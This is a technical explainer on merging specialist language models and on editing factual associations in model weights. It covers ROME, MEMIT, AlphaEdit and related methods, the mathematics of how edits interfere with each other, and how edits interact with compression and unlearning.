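In *DivMerge*, Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025) merged every combination of two to seven text-classification specialists based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and of two to four text-generation specialists based on T5-Base. Performance generally fell and became less predictable as they added tasks, whichever method they used. For text generation with TIES, pairs kept 95.5% of the specialists' performance on average, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. For groups of three, the margin was 19.0 points, so some groups must have merged far worse than others.

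Their own method uses the models' outputs instead of angles. It adjusts each layer's coefficients separately until the merged model's output probabilities on each task's inputs are as close as possible to the specialist's. This needs example inputs but no correct answers, and as few as 25 examples were enough to beat the methods that use no data. Pairs merged this way kept about 99% of the specialists' performance, and the margin for text generation was nearly the same for two tasks (1.05 points) and three (1.09).

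## Do factual edits stay separate when there are many of them?

Researchers can change a single fact in a language model, such as the sport it associates with Michael Jordan, by adding a small matrix to one layer's weights. An exact formula shows how much such an edit disturbs another fact at that layer. A model can hold thousands of these edits quite well if an algorithm computes them together. Most methods that add edits one at a time ruin the model within a few thousand edits, partly because each edit also affects facts with similar internal representations.

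### A weight matrix as a memory

Each MLP block has two weight matrices. The first, followed by an activation function, computes each neuron's activation. The second, W, turns these activations into the vector the block adds to the residual stream. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat W as a memory. The *key* k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of a subject's name, and the *value* Wk carries information about that subject. To edit a fact, they use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer, then change W so that it maps k to v.

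If r = v − Wk is the change the fact needs, the smallest update that achieves it is

ΔW = r·kᵀ/(kᵀk)

and this update changes the output for any other key k' by

r·(kᵀk')/(kᵀk)

If the two keys are orthogonal, the other fact's output doesn't change. If they have equal lengths, the output changes by r times the cosine of the angle between them. The angle between the keys matters here, not the angle between the updates, since two updates can be orthogonal even when their keys are identical.

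With n random keys of equal length in d dimensions, these disturbances add up like the overlaps between random directions, to about √(n/d) times one edit's r. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in many of these tests, has keys with 16,384 entries, so the typical disturbance would be 0.25 times the size of one edit's r after 1,000 edits and 0.78 times after 10,000.

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, uses a slightly different update. It minimizes the total change to the outputs for existing keys, which they summarize in a matrix C = KKᵀ estimated from Wikipedia text. The disturbance becomes

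r·(kᵀC⁻¹k')/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

so the keys now need to be orthogonal under C⁻¹. This is the same kind of whitening as in the causal inner product. If the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) from the example there were keys, an unweighted edit to one would change the output for the other by 0.6r, but a ROME edit wouldn't change it. Whitening also makes √(n/d) a more realistic estimate, because it evens out the directions along which real keys vary most.

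### Together or one after another

Suppose two facts have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both need an output of 1, and the weights start at zero:

| How the edits are made | Final weights | Output for fact 1 | Output for fact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed separately, then added | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fact 1 first, then fact 2 | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |
| Solved together | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

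The joint solution stores both facts exactly, even though their keys overlap. It is the sum of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the probe vectors that separated "cat" from "happy" earlier. Facts outside the batch can still change.

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solves for a whole batch of edits:

ΔW = R·K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the changes required for those keys, and C₀ represents existing knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) notes that ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error in order to disturb other facts less.

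The early results for GPT-J after 10,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering data set, were strikingly different:

| | Edited facts correct | Paraphrases correct | Unrelated facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, all edits together | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

MEMIT also spreads each edit over six layers, so joint computation may not account for the whole difference. But MEMIT also deteriorates when it makes edits one at a time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), its score on neighboring facts in GPT-J fell steadily as the edits accumulated, although ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits.

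### Which facts have overlapping keys?

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended the ROME formula to long sequences of edits and measured the overlap kᵀC⁻¹k'/(kᵀC⁻¹k) for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models. The overlaps averaged zero and most were tiny, but a few were close to 1. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail.

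The cluster near zero is weak evidence about how models arrange facts, since whitening makes even random vectors nearly orthogonal. The large overlaps are more informative. In GPT-J's first layer, seven of the 8,128 pairs had an overlap of 1.00, and the next largest was 0.13. One of the seven was Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit in that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French. Another was Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1.

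Hu and colleagues suggest that these facts are closely related in meaning. A simpler explanation is that the names end in the same token. GPT-J runs the attention and MLP blocks of a layer in parallel, so its first MLP block receives only the current token, and any two names with the same last token have identical keys there. In three GPT-2 models, where attention runs before the MLP block, the overlaps for these two pairs were between 0.71 and 0.98.

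Such pairs can matter more than all the small overlaps combined. If seven in 8,128 pairs share a key, a given fact shares its key with about 8.6 of 10,000 edited facts. If those edits have unrelated r's, together they disturb the fact by about 2.9 (√8.6) times the size of one edit, compared with 0.78 times from random overlaps. The real figure is probably lower, because editors usually change somewhat later layers, where keys contain more of the context.

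Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J with ROME until it forgot unrelated facts, and its confidence in the correct answers fell gradually. That fits the formula but doesn't separate overlap from other causes of damage. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) give more direct evidence in *BetaEdit*. They edited LLaMA3-8B one fact at a time, taking the keys either from the last token of the subject or from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". With subject keys, 96.8% of edits worked after 300 edits and 95.6% after 2,000. With keys from the end of the prompt, the figures were 54.7% and zero, and the model's general knowledge also collapsed. The prompt's last token may also be a worse place to store facts, but the numbers of edits and dimensions were the same in both cases.

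Editing two facts about the same subject causes a similar problem, because ROME and MEMIT derive the key from the subject alone. A second edit to Michael Jordan therefore adds its whole r to the output that the first edit uses.

### Editing only along unused directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts updates to directions that the keys of existing facts don't use, to avoid changing those facts. It estimates these directions from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and multiplies each update by a matrix P that removes the update's components in all other directions. If P times every preserved key is zero, no edit can change a preserved output.

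For example, suppose all the preserved keys have a third entry of zero, and the new key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). AlphaEdit can use the update r·(0, 0, 1.25), which produces r for the new key and zero for the preserved ones. This update is 25% longer than the smallest possible one. If the new key had the same length but a third entry of only 0.1, the update would be ten times as long as the smallest possible one, and it could badly disturb facts missing from the preserved set.

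Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using CounterFact, a data set that replaces true facts with false ones. The scores show how often the model preferred the intended answer to one alternative:

| Model and method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, no editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
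| GPT-J, no editing | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

AlphaEdit was clearly the best method, but it still lowered LLaMA3's score on neighboring facts by more than 21 points. With AlphaEdit, LLaMA3 kept its general language ability through 3,000 edits, while the other methods had nearly destroyed it by 2,000.

The guarantee fails in practice because the preserved keys together span every direction, though some only weakly. *BetaEdit* notes that C typically has no zero eigenvalues, so a strict version of P would remove the whole update. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero, which means each edit slightly affects preserved facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that P is also approximate because it is computed from a finite sample of keys.

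The leaks accumulate. The BetaEdit method puts back a penalty for disturbing preserved facts and extends the protected directions to cover earlier edits. These are the shares of CounterFact edits that worked after 5,000 and 10,000 single edits, when the new answer had to be the model's top choice:

| Method | LLaMA3-8B | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1% / 0% | 74.5% / 27.2% | 85.3% / 0% |
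| AlphaEdit | 0% / 0% | 95.9% / 82.6% | 0% / 0% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% / 73.2% | 96.6% / 86.0% | 90.3% / 78.5% |

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) found a similar limit with batches of 100 in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 the success rate was between 48% and 49% in all four models tested. This score compares just two answers, so random guessing would get 50%. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, which they can't explain. In LLaMA3-8B, scores on general knowledge and reading comprehension fell from roughly 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.1 or below by 10,000 edits. The model also became worse at identifying which requests to refuse.

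### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Facts change over time, so a method that needs every edit in advance has limited use. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show how to add edits one by one and still reach MEMIT's joint solution. In its simplest form, their update from weights W to W' is

W' = W + [r − (W − W₀)k]·kᵀA⁻¹

Here W₀ is the original matrix, r is the change the new fact needs relative to W₀, and A is the sum of kkᵀ over all preserved and edited keys, including the new one. The term (W − W₀)k is what earlier edits have already added to this fact's output. Sequential versions of MEMIT that protect earlier edits use the same formula without this term.

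If the keys and the r's stay bounded, the size of the weights has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of edits. Without the correction term, the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of edits, and for methods that ignore earlier edits, it grows in proportion to the number of edits.

On Qwen3-8B, the share of successful CounterFact edits fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. Between those two points, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, and the size of the edited weight matrices grew by at most 25%. The exact match with joint editing requires the keys and r's to stay fixed, so it holds for a single layer, or for several layers if the method treats them as independent.

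Overlapping keys are probably not the only cause of collapse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, describe a feedback loop in which larger weights lead to larger value vectors, which enlarge the weights further. Rescaling each value vector to its normal length in the original model more than quadrupled the number of edits that methods could sustain. The rescaling reduces r in the disturbance formula but does not change the overlap between keys. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse instead to damage to the directions in which the weight matrix acts most strongly.

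Successive updates also become less independent. In models that process both images and text, *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) finds that early edits change varied sets of weights, while later ones keep changing the same small set. *HiEdit* (2026) compares methods over as many as 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and finds that the earliest edits are the most likely to fail. The formula also predicts this, since earlier edits are followed by more edits that can disturb them.

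### Combining edits with compression and unlearning

Developers often change a model in other ways too, such as compressing it to save memory or trying to make it forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, compression and unlearning, mainly on Llama-3 8B. They applied each pair of methods in both orders, using batches of 50 factual edits.

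The table shows how many edits survived in the better and the worse order. Here, Wanda removes 25% of the weights, and GPTQ and AWQ store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Gradient difference and RMU are unlearning methods.

| Combination | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT and Wanda | 95% | 71% |
| MEMIT and AWQ | 93% | 92% |
| Fine-tuning and GPTQ | 79% | 43% |
| MEMIT and gradient difference | 93% | 53% |
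| MEMIT and RMU | 97% | 96% |

Adding two fixed vectors to the weights gives the same result in either order. Order matters for these methods because each one calculates its change from the weights it receives. An edit made after compression can compensate for compression errors, while one made before may lose precision. Accordingly, removing weights first and editing afterwards usually worked better. With GPTQ, however, editing first worked better, so this explanation is incomplete.

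These differences would not have shown up on standard benchmarks. The order in which MEMIT and Wanda were applied changed edit success by 24 points but made no measurable difference to MMLU accuracy. The good results for MEMIT and RMU may be partly due to their different subjects, since the edits concerned ordinary facts and the unlearning targeted biological and cyber weapons.

### What the formula leaves out

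The formula describes the output of one weight matrix, but later layers process that output nonlinearly. MEMIT accounts for this by editing one layer at a time and recomputing the keys before it edits the next. Some architectures also make editing harder. In Gemma-2, AlphaEdit's success rate on CounterFact was only 45%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is an extra normalization step after the MLP block, which can rescale an edit before it reaches the residual stream.

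An edit has to spill over to similar keys to work on paraphrases, because the key for "Michael Jordan" varies with the preceding text. The edit works in a new sentence only if the new key overlaps strongly with the one used for editing. ROME therefore averages the key over many random opening phrases, which helps edits carry over to other wordings (*Rebuilding ROME*, 2024). This only partly works. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues got the new answer for 91.3% of the original prompts but only 49.0% of the paraphrases.

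Some facts should change together. Hu and colleagues tested two sentences that place the University of Washington in Seattle, one using "is based in" and the other "is located in". Their overlap in GPT-J's first layer is 1.00, the same as for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, but here an edit to one should carry over to the other.

Other consequences of an edit may involve keys that barely overlap. If an edit moves the university to Portland, the model should also stop naming it when asked to list Seattle's universities. That prompt starts from Seattle instead of the university, and ROME's edits work in only one direction, from the subject to the new fact about it. Locality tests usually check only facts that should stay the same, so a model that still listed the university in Seattle could get a perfect score.
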